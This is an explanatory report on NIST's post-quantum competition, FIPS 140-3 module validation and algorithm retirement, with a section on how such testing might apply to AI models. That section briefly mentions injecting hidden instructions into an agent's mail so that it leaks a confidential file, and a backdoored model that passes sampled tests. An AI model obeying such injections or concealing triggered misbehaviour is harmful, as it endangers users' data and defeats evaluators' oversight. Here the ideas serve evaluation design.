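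Civilian testing seems to have become less open at the same time. Hickok cites news from days after the order that the administration had asked CAISI, NIST's AI center, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government also has means of influence beyond the voluntary framework. By July, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would have reason to consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for the NSA's review.

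## How well did the post-quantum competition find weak designs?

In 2016 NIST began its largest competition so far, to find public-key methods that would resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions and by 2025 had chosen five. Nobody has publicly broken any of the five, but cryptographers have found attacks on about half of the 69. Two of the failed designs, Rainbow and SIKE, had withstood attack for more than a decade before researchers broke them in 2022. This could mean that public testing removes weak designs before they become standards, or that designs fail so often and so late that the survivors are riskier than people assume.

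### What a quantum computer would break

RSA fails if somebody can split a large number into its factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do this quickly by looking for repetition. The toy RSA key used earlier relied on the number 33. Dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves the remainders 10, 1, 10, 1, a cycle of two steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 10. Of the numbers on either side of it, 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, and 11 shares the factor 11. Some starting numbers don't work as 10 does here, and the attacker then tries another. For a real key the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find its length. A variant of the method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

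Ciphers such as AES are much less vulnerable to quantum attack. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, finds a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps, and a 256-bit key raises that to 2^128, as the security consultancy Latacora's *Cryptographic Right Answers* explains. NIST therefore needed new public-key methods but could keep its ciphers.

No quantum computer could break a common size of RSA key when the competition began. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) quotes a National Academies report that found it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to do so within a decade. The report still considered new standards critical, because changing over takes so long. An eavesdropper can also record messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists.

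### From 69 submissions to five

NIST wanted methods for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel and for signing messages. Each design had to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. NIST followed the procedure of the AES competition but planned from the start to choose more than one winner.

In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) tabulates how the number of candidates fell. The table in this section compares his figures with those for a separate signature competition that NIST opened in 2022.

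| Stage | Main competition | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for round one | 69 (December 2017) | 40 (2023) |
| Round two | 26 (January 2019) | 14 (October 2024) |
| Round three | 15 (July 2020) | 9 (May 2026) |
| After round three | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study (July 2022) | Expected around 2028 |

In 2022 NIST chose Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. It kept four other key-agreement designs for more study, namely BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE. In August 2024 Kyber became FIPS 203, Dilithium FIPS 204 and SPHINCS+ FIPS 205. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup for Kyber and said it expected to finish that standard in 2027.

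Falcon's standard, FIPS 206, is still unfinished. In September 2025 Perlner, a NIST mathematician, reported in *FIPS 206 Status Update* that the draft was "basically written, awaiting approval". In May 2026 Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure*. The software company wolfSSL reported in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* that no public draft had appeared. In August 2026 Encryption Consulting still listed the standard as unfinished.

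Part of the difficulty is turning Falcon's mathematics into safe software. Falcon uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and two processors may round differently. If a signer therefore produces two different signatures from what should be the same calculation, the difference can reveal information about the private key. Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025), in *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, expected the final standard in late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks optimistic, because the first three standards took about a year from draft to approval.

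### What lattice schemes rely on

Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all depend on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and it is difficult to find the grid point nearest to a given point off the grid.

Kyber hides its secret in equations with small deliberate errors. Suppose the secret is a = 2 and b = 3, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17. Then 4a + 7b = 12 and 5a + 9b = 3, and anyone who sees these equations can solve them with school algebra. If the owner instead publishes 13 and 2 as the answers, each off by one, the same algebra gives the wrong secret, a = 1 and b = 11. With only two unknowns, an attacker can still find the secret by testing all 289 possible pairs against a few more equations. The smallest version of Kyber has 512 unknowns, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover them, even with a quantum computer.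 The error-free answers form a grid, called a lattice, and the published answers lie just off it.

Falcon uses the same kind of problem to sign. The message's hash gives a target point, and the signature is a lattice point close to it. The signer can find one because the private key describes the lattice with short steps that are nearly at right angles. The public key describes the same lattice with long, slanting steps, which are enough to check a signature but not to make one.

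All three winners also use a shortcut. They generate whole blocks of the coefficients in their equations from a single row by a fixed rule, instead of listing each one. This makes keys much smaller, but it adds a regularity that an attacker might one day exploit. Another entry, FrodoKEM, avoided this regularity, but two computers using its smallest version exchange about 19,300 bytes to agree on a key, compared with about 1,600 for Kyber. NIST decided that FrodoKEM could "likely wait" because of its performance. Bernstein questions whether users would notice the difference, since the calculation takes each side about a millisecond and the median web page is over two million bytes. But NIST had reason to care about size, because the standard also had to suit small devices and poor connections.

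### Why NIST wanted more than one family

A serious attack on structured lattices could break Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon together. SPHINCS+ would then be the only 2022 winner left, as the security blog flyingpenguin points out in *NIST Announces Third Round Post Quantum Signatures*. SPHINCS+ is probably the safest of the four because it needs only a sound hash function, but its signatures take up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 666 for Falcon's smallest.

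HQC is a backup for Kyber from a different family of algorithms. It relies on error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to repair noisy transmissions. The sender adds so many errors that only someone with the private key can remove them. HQC has to send several times as much data as Kyber, so NIST treats it as a backup rather than a replacement.

NIST opened a new call for signature designs in September 2022 to look beyond structured lattices, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. NIST received 50 submissions and accepted 40. By December 2025, 14 designs were left, and Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked outsiders on NIST's behalf to keep attacking them and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs.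 Nine advanced in May 2026 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026): FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reports that this round should last about two years, and NIST plans a conference on the work in 2027, according to ExecutiveGov.

The nine candidates come from four mathematical families. Only HAWK uses lattices, and *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) explains that it relies on different assumptions from Dilithium and Falcon. The candidates are still less varied than this suggests, because MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV all rely on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once and descend from one design of the late 1990s. A new attack on that design could weaken all four. One of the competition's worst failures had already occurred in the same family.

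### Rainbow

Rainbow, published in 2005, also belongs to the quadratic family. NIST named it as one of three signature finalists in the third round, alongside Dilithium and Falcon. In February 2022, about four months before NIST announced the winners, Ward Beullens showed how to calculate a Rainbow private key from the public key. His attack took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop (Beullens 2022, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*).

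In the version he broke, the public key consists of 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, each of which can take 16 values. A signature is a set of 96 values that makes the equations produce the hash of the message. The signer can find one because the equations have a hidden set of special solutions, arranged in layers, that only the private key reveals.

Beullens's attack starts with a random guess. About one time in 16, the guess has a useful relation to one of the hidden solutions, which must then satisfy 64 linear equations that anyone can work out from the public key. These equations eliminate two thirds of the unknowns, leaving 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns, which a laptop can solve. If they have no solution, the guess was wrong and the attacker makes another. Once the attacker has found one hidden solution, the rest of the private key is fairly easy to recover.

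The 53-hour break applies to the smallest parameters of Rainbow's second-round submission. The designers had since enlarged the scheme slightly, and their larger versions would still have taken far too long to break. But Beullens's methods beat every earlier attack on all the parameters the team had submitted, and NIST did not choose Rainbow.

The attack was not a complete surprise, because cryptanalysts had found weaknesses in Rainbow in 2006 and 2008, and Beullens had published an earlier attack in 2020, which Rainbow's designers answered in a reply. Beullens was also a competitor, whose own quadratic scheme, LUOV, was eliminated after the second round, when a group that included Rainbow designers broke it. Rivalry between designers helped expose weak designs here, as it had in the AES competition, but it took more than four years to break Rainbow.

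### SIKE

SIKE had reached an even later stage. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved it to a fourth round and called it "an attractive candidate for standardization" because its keys and messages were small. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a private key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour, on one core of an almost ten-year-old Intel Xeon server processor. They later cut the time to about ten minutes. According to Bernstein, other researchers have since broken the largest version, which was meant to withstand an attack of 2^256 steps, in 11 seconds.

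SIKE relied on isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Two parties started from the same public curve, and each followed a secret path of isogenies to a new curve, which it published. Finding the path between two given curves still seems hard. But each party also had to publish where its secret path sent certain agreed points, so that both could arrive at the same shared secret.

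Those extra points were the weakness. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 for purposes unrelated to cryptography. With the theorem and the published points, an attacker can join two curves into a more complicated object and test a guess about one part of the path. The object splits into two curves again if the guess is right, and almost certainly does not if it is wrong, so the attacker can find the path a little at a time. In the smallest version of SIKE, one party's path has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so a few hundred tests can replace searching some 3^137 paths.

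The method underlying SIKE dated from 2011, and one advertisement for it had included the phrase "a decade unscathed". Some experts had doubts, but nobody had come close to a practical attack. In 2021 Microsoft, whose researchers helped design SIKE, had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a smaller version, and the new attack broke it in minutes.

Cloudflare and Google had already tested SIKE in a large experiment on real connections. They combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. That precaution mattered because the attacks on SIKE and Rainbow don't need a quantum computer. Anyone who had replaced RSA with either scheme alone would have been less safe than before.

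### How often do survivors fail?

Bernstein tries to work out how much a design's survival proves. Suppose cryptographers publish 1,000 designs, and attackers publicly break 100 within three years and 10 more over the next twelve years. A competition that picks a random survivor after three years chooses from 900 designs, at least 10 of them breakable, so the chance of a bad winner is at least 10 in 900, or about 1.1 percent. Cryptographers usually worry about far smaller risks, such as a one in 2^64 chance that a user's key is weak.

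Those numbers are only an illustration, but Bernstein counted actual failures in another paper, *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023). By then, attacks had brought 48 percent of the 69 original submissions below the required level of security. A quarter of the submissions that nobody had broken by the end of the first round had failed since. Of the submissions NIST selected for the second round, 36 percent had failed.

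The last figure is embarrassing for NIST, since its selections did worse than the unbroken designs as a whole. One explanation is that NIST preferred fast, compact designs, which tend to be weaker. Bernstein argues in *Cryptographic competitions* that choosing the most efficient survivor could therefore be riskier than choosing one at random. A more innocent explanation is that cryptanalysts concentrate on designs that may become standards. Few people bother to attack a design that NIST has already rejected, so some of the rejected designs may have equally serious weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

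The figures also count any shortfall against the required level as a failure, even if the attack would still take far too much computation to carry out. They also average over designs of very different ages and kinds. SPHINCS+ can hardly fail unless its hash function does, and mathematicians have studied lattice problems for decades. Bernstein entered NTRU Prime, which lost, but he also helped design SPHINCS+, which won. His warnings about rushed selection fit his cautious taste in design, but they apply to SPHINCS+ too.

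### Did the process work, or was it lucky?

The case for the process is that NIST standardized neither Rainbow nor SIKE, so no agency had to withdraw a standard or replace equipment. Outsiders found the weaknesses in both without access to secret documents and published them in enough detail for anyone to check. By contrast, NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator with a known problem, for seven years. Even Bernstein, despite his criticism, writes that he can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without a competition.

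Timing is the weak point in that case. NIST chose the AES winner 28 months after the deadline for entries. On the same schedule, it would have picked its post-quantum winners in April 2020, when Rainbow and SIKE both looked sound. NIST deserves credit for avoiding that choice by giving the field more time. But it had no rule for deciding how much time was enough, and Kani's theorem had been public since 1997.

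More candidates also mean less scrutiny for each. Bernstein points out that few people can do this kind of analysis, and a competition adds to their work by attracting designs that would not otherwise exist. The AES entrants had 15 similar ciphers to attack, while the post-quantum entrants had 69 designs from several branches of mathematics, and an expert on lattices may be of little help in analyzing isogenies. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE both came after NIST had reduced the field to 15 or fewer. That fits the idea that narrowing the list concentrates attention, though two cases cannot prove it.

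Rainbow and SIKE also each added structure to an older, simpler idea to make it more efficient, and the attacks exploited that structure. Rainbow added layers to the UOV design, which is still a candidate. Bernstein notes that the attacks on SIKE do not seem to work against an older isogeny system, which does not publish the extra points that SIKE did. Kyber also adds structure for efficiency, by arranging its coefficients in regular blocks. This is a better reason to keep a backup than the overall failure rate, because it identifies the part of the design most likely to be weak. It is not evidence of a flaw, though, and far more people have studied Kyber's structure than ever studied SIKE's.

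The competition was therefore good at finding weak designs but poor at showing when it had found them all. NIST has partly allowed for this by choosing HQC and looking for more signature schemes. Users can protect themselves further by combining a new method with an old one, as Cloudflare and Google did, although NIST declined to require this in FIPS 203.

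## How are cryptographic products tested, and could AI models be tested that way?

A sound algorithm does not protect data if a programmer implements it wrongly or leaves the key where an attacker can read it. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, has checked products for such mistakes since 1995. A module is the part of a product that does the cryptography, such as a software library, a chip or an encrypted USB drive. Vendors pay private laboratories to test their modules, and the program reviews the laboratories' reports and issues the certificates. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) reports more than 1,000 active validations and more than 5,000 since the program began. Federal agencies must use validated modules, and NIST treats data encrypted with anything else as unprotected plaintext.

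### What the laboratories check

The requirements come from FIPS 140-3, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, it refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST adds its own rules in Special Publications and on web pages, which are easier to change. A government can therefore base a strict testing program on a standard that a consensus body wrote.

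FIPS 140-3 has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and self-tests but almost no physical protection, so it suits software. At Level 2, hardware must show signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, and operators must log in under a role such as administrator. At Level 3, operators log in as individuals, and a device must usually erase its keys when somebody opens the case. A Level 4 device must detect a break-in from any side and protect its keys if an attacker pushes the temperature or voltage outside normal limits. A Level 1 library may run the same AES as a Level 4 device, because the levels don't measure the strength of the cipher.

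Each algorithm in a module also needs its own certificate, and the testing for this is automated. A NIST server sends inputs, the module returns its outputs, and the server compares them with the correct answers. Every correct implementation of SHA-256 gives the same output for the same input, so one wrong digit is a failure and nobody has to judge the result.

This method fails for the source of randomness that seeds the keys, because a random source has no correct output to check against. NIST therefore has a separate procedure in which the vendor explains why its source is unpredictable and supplies samples for statistical analysis. The software company Geomys told its customers that the laboratory asked for an extra 300 million samples for one recent source. The explanation matters as much as the samples, because the digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests for randomness even though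 anyone can calculate them.

### One module's route to a certificate

Many companies use the programming language Go for server software. *The FIPS 140-3 Go Cryptographic Module* (Valsorda, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2025) describes how Geomys and Google's Go team prepared Go's cryptographic library for validation. Version 1.0.0 reached users in February 2025. A laboratory tested it on 23 combinations of operating system and processor. Google and other companies paid for some of them, and Geomys paid for the rest.

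In May 2025 the module joined NIST's public list of modules in process. That October Geomys had to amend the module after a clarification of the rules on checking new key pairs (Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 October update*, 2025). In November nearly 40 modules were still ahead of it. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) reported that the module had received certificate number 5247, about a year after the listing and 15 months after the software's release.

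The next version, 1.26.0, came out in February 2026 and was validated faster. Its laboratory tests were already complete, but it could not join the validation queue until its source of randomness had a certificate, and Geomys had learned that the wait for one could be up to three months. NIST issued that certificate in March after what Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 March update* (2026) called "quite a bit of back and forth", some of it about the names of operating environments. The module's own certificate expires on 12 November 2031. Certificates normally last five years, so the program must have issued it in mid-November 2026, about nine months after the release.

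### How long the queue is now

Waiting times used to be much longer. By February 2024 the program had validated only 19 modules under FIPS 140-3, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST began issuing interim certificates, which last two years and follow a less rigorous review. Lawlor (2025), who heads a testing laboratory, thinks they did little to shorten the wait. He counted 236 modules in process that September, seven validations in August and September, and a staff of about 15. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Amazon module that joined the in-process list in May 2025 spent 377 days there, at least 301 of them waiting for a review to begin.

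The backlog has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 183 modules on 23 November 2026. Of the 174 it named, only 12 were waiting for a first review, and eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. A review can't start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee, so unpaid fees may explain such delays. A separate list showed another 226 modules still at the laboratories on 28 November, a few of them since March 2024, but NIST publishes that list as a marketing service for vendors and doesn't know when the laboratories' reports will arrive.

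The program's managers had told laboratories that they aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly by narrowing reviews of simple modules. The shorter wait therefore doesn't prove that reviewers look as closely as before. NIST is also trying to automate more of the work. According to the laboratory atsec, NIST's cybersecurity center has brought program staff, laboratories and vendors together for this, with a special focus on the test report.

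The delays have held back NIST's own post-quantum standards, and the buyers for whom NIST wrote them were among the last to get them. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, included two of the standards in April 2025 but didn't get its certificate until November 2026. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either standard more than two years after NIST published them. Browsers already used post-quantum key agreement by then.

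### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST planned to move all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list on 21 or 22 September 2026 (its transition page gives both dates). The move seems to have gone ahead, but the evidence comes from secondary sources. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* describes it in the past tense, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) still gave the date as 21 September when it was updated two days later. NIST's page was last updated in March 2025 and gives only the plan.

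Agencies may keep using modules with historical status in existing systems but should not include them in new purchases. If the program revokes a module's certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

### Certified products with flaws

A certificate covers one exact version of a module. If the vendor changes the code, even to fix a security hole, the new version isn't covered until the program accepts it. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. A version can stay unchanged for as long as its certificate lasts, which for OpenSSL 3.1.2 is until March 2030, according to OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison warns that ordinary maintenance can also leave software different from the version that was certified, though his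 employer sells a validated Linux.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has separate procedures for updates and for flaws discovered after validation. Geomys plans a new validation at least once a year, and whenever it can't work around a vulnerability by changing code outside the module. Keeping the module small makes this practical, because programmers can fix the code around it without a new validation.

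Validation can also miss serious flaws. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several, including ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017. A library in Infineon's security chips generated the prime numbers for RSA keys in a narrow pattern. The keys worked and their signatures verified, so testing individual answers could not reveal the flaw. But anyone who knew the pattern could factor a public key of a common size in roughly 100 processor-years of computation, which an attacker could divide among thousands of rented machines.

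In another case the testing regime caused the flaw. The certified model of the YubiKey, a login token, ran the self-tests that FIPS requires, and these left behind predictable data that ended up in the first random numbers generated after start-up. The ordinary consumer model was safer. These cases were selected for being embarrassing, so they can't show how often validated products fail compared with others. They show that validation establishes only whether a module does what the standard requires. Products with Dual_EC_DRBG passed because NIST had approved the generator.

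Valsorda and colleagues, who went through the process, write that FIPS 140 "doesn't necessarily improve security". They think the operating system is the best place to generate random numbers, but the rules in effect required a generator inside the program. They built one that also mixes in 128 bits from the operating system at every request, though the rules give no credit for those bits.

### Accredited laboratories and developers' fees

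About 15 officials can oversee more than a thousand active certificates because outside laboratories do the testing. An AI program could also use laboratories, and some bills would require outside evaluators. But accreditation certifies that a laboratory can carry out a known test. In cryptography, the tests are written down and individual testers take a competency exam. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so two accredited laboratories might test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Before accrediting any laboratories, NIST could check for such disagreement by giving several of them the same model and comparing their results.

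Letting AI developers pay the laboratories that test their models would be riskier than the same arrangement is in cryptography. A laboratory that depends on its customers has a reason to please them. The CMVP limits this problem because government reviewers read the laboratory's report and a server marks the algorithm tests. Lawlor counted about 100 vendors with modules in testing, so a laboratory that loses one still has many potential customers. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a laboratory that failed one company's model might lose much of its income. The government could reduce the pressure by collecting the fees and choosing which laboratory tests each model.

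Those companies should be able to afford the testing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the cost of a FIPS 140-3 validation at $200,000 or more, including consultants. That is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, although a much more thorough AI evaluation would cost more.

### Levels for AI models

Security levels would be easiest to apply to protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, much as anyone who extracts a key can read the messages it protects. In both cases, a laboratory can test locks, logins and networks.

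Levels of resistance to misuse are harder to define. One could rate safeguards by how long a skilled team needs to get past them, but the result would depend on the team. Someone other than the customer would also have to set the minimum level, based on what the model can do. A buyer can choose a FIPS level because the buyer's own data is at stake, but if a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims probably had no say in the purchase.

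### Testing a model that changes

A year-long review would be useless for many AI models, because developers would replace them before the certificate arrived. Models also lack the small, fixed boundary that makes cryptographic revalidation manageable. Further training can change weights throughout a model, so training meant to stop one kind of dangerous answer may also affect unrelated answers.

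Retesting could instead depend on the size of the change. A newly trained model, or an old one that gains the ability to run code, would need the full evaluation. After a smaller update, the laboratory could rerun all the earlier automated tests and give experts a few days to attack the new version. Developers should be able to release urgent repairs before they are tested, so that nobody leaves a known flaw in place to keep a certificate. Certificates would have to expire within months.

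A separate filter that screens requests and answers is the closest AI equivalent of a cryptographic module, since a developer could keep it unchanged while updating the model. The laboratory would still have to test the filter and the model together, because a filter that is good enough for a weak model may let through a stronger model's answers that it was not built to recognize.

Known-answer tests can work for AI when the effect of a model's work is easy to check, even if many differently worded replies would be safe. To test the mail-reading agent described earlier, a laboratory could send it 1,000 messages with hidden instructions and count how often it sends out a confidential file. The messages would have to be new each time, or the developer could train the model to pass. NIST's server can produce new inputs for a cipher with almost no effort, but people may have to write and check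 good AI tests by hand.

For advice about a pathogen, no such check exists, and experts have to judge the answers or measure how much the model helps people. The test for random sources is a better precedent here than the known-answer test, because it combines many samples with a written argument for why the design should work. Sampling can still miss rare failures. A model that misbehaved only on seeing a secret phrase could pass, just as the digits of pi pass statistical tests for randomness even though they are predictable.

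### RAND's four models

Someone also has to require testing. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They concluded that such regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance, and that weakness in any of these leads to security gaps.

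The study covers protection against theft, misuse and compromise, which is narrower than AI safety as a whole. It proposes four models:

| Model | Who takes part | Checks | Penalty | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All high-risk developers, under a new law | Audits, inspections, government attempts to break in | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
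| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Outside assessors, regular scans | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors, regular scans | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | No formal regime | None | Low | Low | Low |

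The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues don't say which regime is best. They argue that government-led regimes may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, and that a milder view of the risk favors lighter regimes.

The CMVP most resembles authorization for federal use, since vendors take part because of purchasing rules. It had detailed requirements, independent testing and a real penalty, but a shortage of reviewers kept vendors waiting for years. Government-enforced standards would need even more staff, because officials would have to inspect companies and try to break into their systems as well as read reports. An AI program should therefore hire and train its reviewers before the government makes its certificates compulsory.

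## How are outdated cryptographic standards retired?

A product's FIPS 140 certificate normally expires after five years, but the algorithms in the product have no fixed lifetime. NIST retires an algorithm by changing its status, usually on a date it publishes years ahead. Most of these schedules are in SP 800-131A, but the one for public-key methods that a quantum computer could break is in an internal report, IR 8547, which NIST finished in October 2026. NIST has extended some deadlines by years and brought others forward. Federal agencies kept using DES and SHA-1 long after the first serious warnings about them.

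### What the status terms mean

*Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (SP 800-131A; Barker and Roginsky, 2019) defines four terms for an algorithm's status. An acceptable algorithm has no known security risk if agencies follow NIST's guidance. Agencies may still use a deprecated algorithm, but they must accept some risk. They may not use a disallowed algorithm to protect new data. Legacy use means that agencies may use the algorithm only on data they have already protected, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

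One algorithm can have two statuses at once. Since the start of 2024, agencies have been barred from encrypting with Triple DES, but they may still decrypt with it, because otherwise they would lose access to their archives. There used to be a fifth status, restricted, but Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) announced that it would disappear after 2015. It let agencies keep using a weaker, two-key version of Triple DES if they encrypted no more than 2^20 blocks, about eight megabytes, with any one key.

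A published end date helps buyers plan, because equipment lasts a long time. Suppose an agency buys a firewall in 2027 that supports only RSA and elliptic curves, and expects to run it for ten years. The agency will have to accept a known risk from 2031 and replace the firewall by the end of 2035, earlier than planned. An agency that knows these dates can insist on a model that the vendor can upgrade. The date also helps vendors, because without one, each has a reason to delay spending on stronger algorithms until its rivals do the same.

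### Three retirements

The table covers DES and its stopgap successor Triple DES, the hash function SHA-1, and the public-key methods vulnerable to quantum attack. The last column shows when NIST stopped approving each algorithm for new data, because there is no record of when the last machine stops running it.

| Algorithm | First serious warning | Announced end date | End of approved use for new data |
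|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977: critics describe a machine to search every key | May 2007 (announced in 2005) | May 2007 |
| Triple DES | 2016: practical attack on its 64-bit blocks | 2030 (announced in 2005), then the end of 2023 (announced in 2019) | End of 2023 |
| SHA-1 in digital signatures | 2005: shortcut for finding two files with the same hash | End of 2010 (announced in 2006), then the end of 2013 (announced in 2011) | End of 2013 |
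| SHA-1 in other uses | 2005: the same shortcut | End of 2030 (announced in 2022) | Not yet |
| RSA, elliptic curves and related methods | 1994: Shor's quantum algorithm | End of 2035 (draft in 2024, final in 2026) | Not yet |

DES is the most discouraging case, because officials reviewed it every five years or so and still renewed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to replace it with its own secret designs, but banks objected that they had already built DES into their systems. By 1999, people had found DES keys in public contests, and NIST renewed the standard only for old systems. It withdrew DES in 2005, after AES was ready, and gave agencies two more years to stop using it.

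The government began retiring SHA-1 before anyone had publicly carried out a practical attack on it. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced that they could find two files with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2^69 steps, compared with 2^80 by brute force. An attacker could use such a pair to get a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one. Nobody publicly produced a pair until 2017, three years after agencies had to stop signing with SHA-1. Some other uses of SHA-1, such as checking a message with a shared secret key, don't depend on such pairs being hard to find, which helps explain why NIST allowed those uses until 2030.

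NIST brought its deadline for retiring Triple DES forward by seven years. The cipher encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, which can take 2^64 values. Because of the birthday paradox, two encrypted blocks will probably match after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes. In the cipher's usual mode, an eavesdropper can use a match to work out how the two original blocks differ. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this in 2016 to recover a web login token in less than two days. NIST could move the deadline because a replacement, AES, had been available since 2001.

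### The quantum deadlines and the changes of 2026

In its 2024 draft of IR 8547, NIST proposed to deprecate only the weakest approved public keys after 2030, such as 2,048-bit RSA keys. Longer keys would have stayed acceptable until NIST disallowed them after 2035. In a reply to Moody's (2024) announcement, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Mike Gardiner thought it odd to treat a method as acceptable until a few months before its prohibition. He suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. This makes technical sense because a quantum computer that could break a 2,048-bit RSA key would not need to be much larger to break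 a 3,072-bit one.

Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), set earlier deadlines for the most sensitive civilian systems. National security systems instead follow the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), and Stern (2026) gives its default dates.

| Date | Civilian federal systems | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No general deadline | New acquisitions must resist quantum attack |
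| 2030 | Most sensitive systems must use post-quantum key agreement by 31 December; older methods are deprecated afterwards | All equipment should be capable of resisting quantum attack |
| 2031 | Most sensitive systems must use post-quantum signatures by 31 December | All systems should resist quantum attack |
| 2035 | Remaining systems should finish the move; older methods are disallowed afterwards | No separate date |

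The NSA's CNSA 2.0 also allows only the largest versions of the algorithms in FIPS 203 and FIPS 204 for general use, whereas civilian agencies may use the smaller ones too.

Two days after the order, the budget director told agencies how to carry it out. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) extended the early deadlines to other systems with highly sensitive data, including any whose data is expected to still be sensitive in 2030. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit plans that followed IR 8547. NIST published the final version of IR 8547 five days after that deadline, so agencies had to write their plans from the draft.

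The order also requires the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose, by about 19 December 2026, that "covered contractors" comply with NIST's FIPS by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define "covered contractors", so the final rule could cover contractors' own systems, which fall outside NIST's standards under the narrower reading of current law.

### What sets the dates

Deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption have to come well before the first quantum computer that can break it, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and decrypt them once such a computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years until its owner has moved to new algorithms, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old ones. If x + y > z, some of the data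 is at risk.

Suppose a clinic started the move in 2026, will finish in 2030 and must keep its records secret for 20 years. Here x + y is 24, so a quantum computer built before 2050 could expose some records that still need protection. If the clinic finishes in 2035, that date becomes 2055. *Quantum Computing* (2026), from Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that most industry experts expect such a machine, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Finishing earlier protects messages sent in the intervening years, but not those that somebody has already recorded.

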